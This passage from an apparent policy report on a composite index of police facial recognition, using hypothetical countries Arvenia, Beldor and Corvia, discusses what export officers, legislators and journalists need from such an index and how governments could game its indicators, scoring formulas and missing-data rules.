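An export licensing officer needs evidence about a particular buyer and product, which Beldor's arithmetic mean of 4.2 does not provide. If Beldor's police apply for a second facial recognition system, the relevant facts are that 18 of every 20 searches targeted critics and that nobody outside the police can stop them. Those facts support a refusal whatever the composite score is. For Corvia, the missing values give the officer a reason to demand search logs and an independent audit before approving anything.

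A legislator needs to know what to change. Arvenia's parliament would learn little from ranking first among three countries, but it could use the finding that 4 in every 2,000 searches fail the tests, especially if most of the failures came from one police force or had the same legal defect. It would also need scores for earlier years, calculated under the same rules, to see whether a reform had worked.

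Journalists most need something short, but a composite score tempts them to write about which country ranked first. A profile can be nearly as short. For example, Arvenia's police run many searches but few abusive ones, Beldor's police mostly search for critics, and outsiders don't know what Corvia's police do. The index should link each score to its sources so that reporters can check a claim before printing it, and it should show the range wherever it shows the rank.

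### How governments could game the scores

Once a score affects aid, licences or reputation, governments have a reason to improve the score instead of their conduct. Munck warns that a list of questions without full rules for measuring the answers leaves room for political manipulation. The coding rules should therefore be complete before any government sees its score, though each indicator will still have its own weaknesses.

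| Indicator | How a government could improve its score | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Call a police camera network "traffic management", or have a contractor own it | Code what the system does and who can use it |
| Intensity of use | Put thousands of faces into one logged search, or ask another agency to run it | Count faces searched, and include requests to other agencies |
| Abuse | Run many routine searches so that abusive ones become a smaller share | Report abuses per 100,000 residents as well as per search |
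| Legal constraint | Pass a strict law with a broad national security exemption | Score the exemption, and check a sample of real cases |
| Oversight | Create a commission with no access to logs, or submit hopeless requests for it to refuse | Have outsiders recheck a random sample of approvals |

A government can lower the abusive share of its searches by adding lawful ones. If Arvenia's police doubled their searches to 4,000 per 100,000 residents and all the extra searches were lawful, the abusive share would halve from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, but 4 people per 100,000 would still be wronged each year. The rate per resident can also mislead, because it doesn't show how selectively a small system targets critics, so an index should report both measures.

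The formula affects which way of gaming the composite raises it most. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that when good scores can fully compensate for bad ones, the way to raise a composite with the least effort is to improve whichever component is easiest to improve. Suppose Beldor sets up an impressive-looking commission and coders raise its oversight score from 1 to 6, although the police go on searching for critics. Its arithmetic mean rises from 4.2 to 5.2. Its geometric mean rises more, from 2.7 to 3.9, because that formula is especially sensitive to increases in very low scores. Under the cap, Beldor stays at 1 until the police stop searching for critics.

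Governments can also exploit how an index handles missing data. If the index fills blanks with averages, any government worse than average gains by withholding its records. Ranking countries by the bottom of their range would remove that incentive, but it would put Corvia below Beldor on the five-score mean, and it would punish poor states that have never had the staff to compile statistics. It would be fairer to publish the whole range and name the missing record, such as "no face-search logs since 2024". Corvia's police could then narrow the range by releasing the logs.
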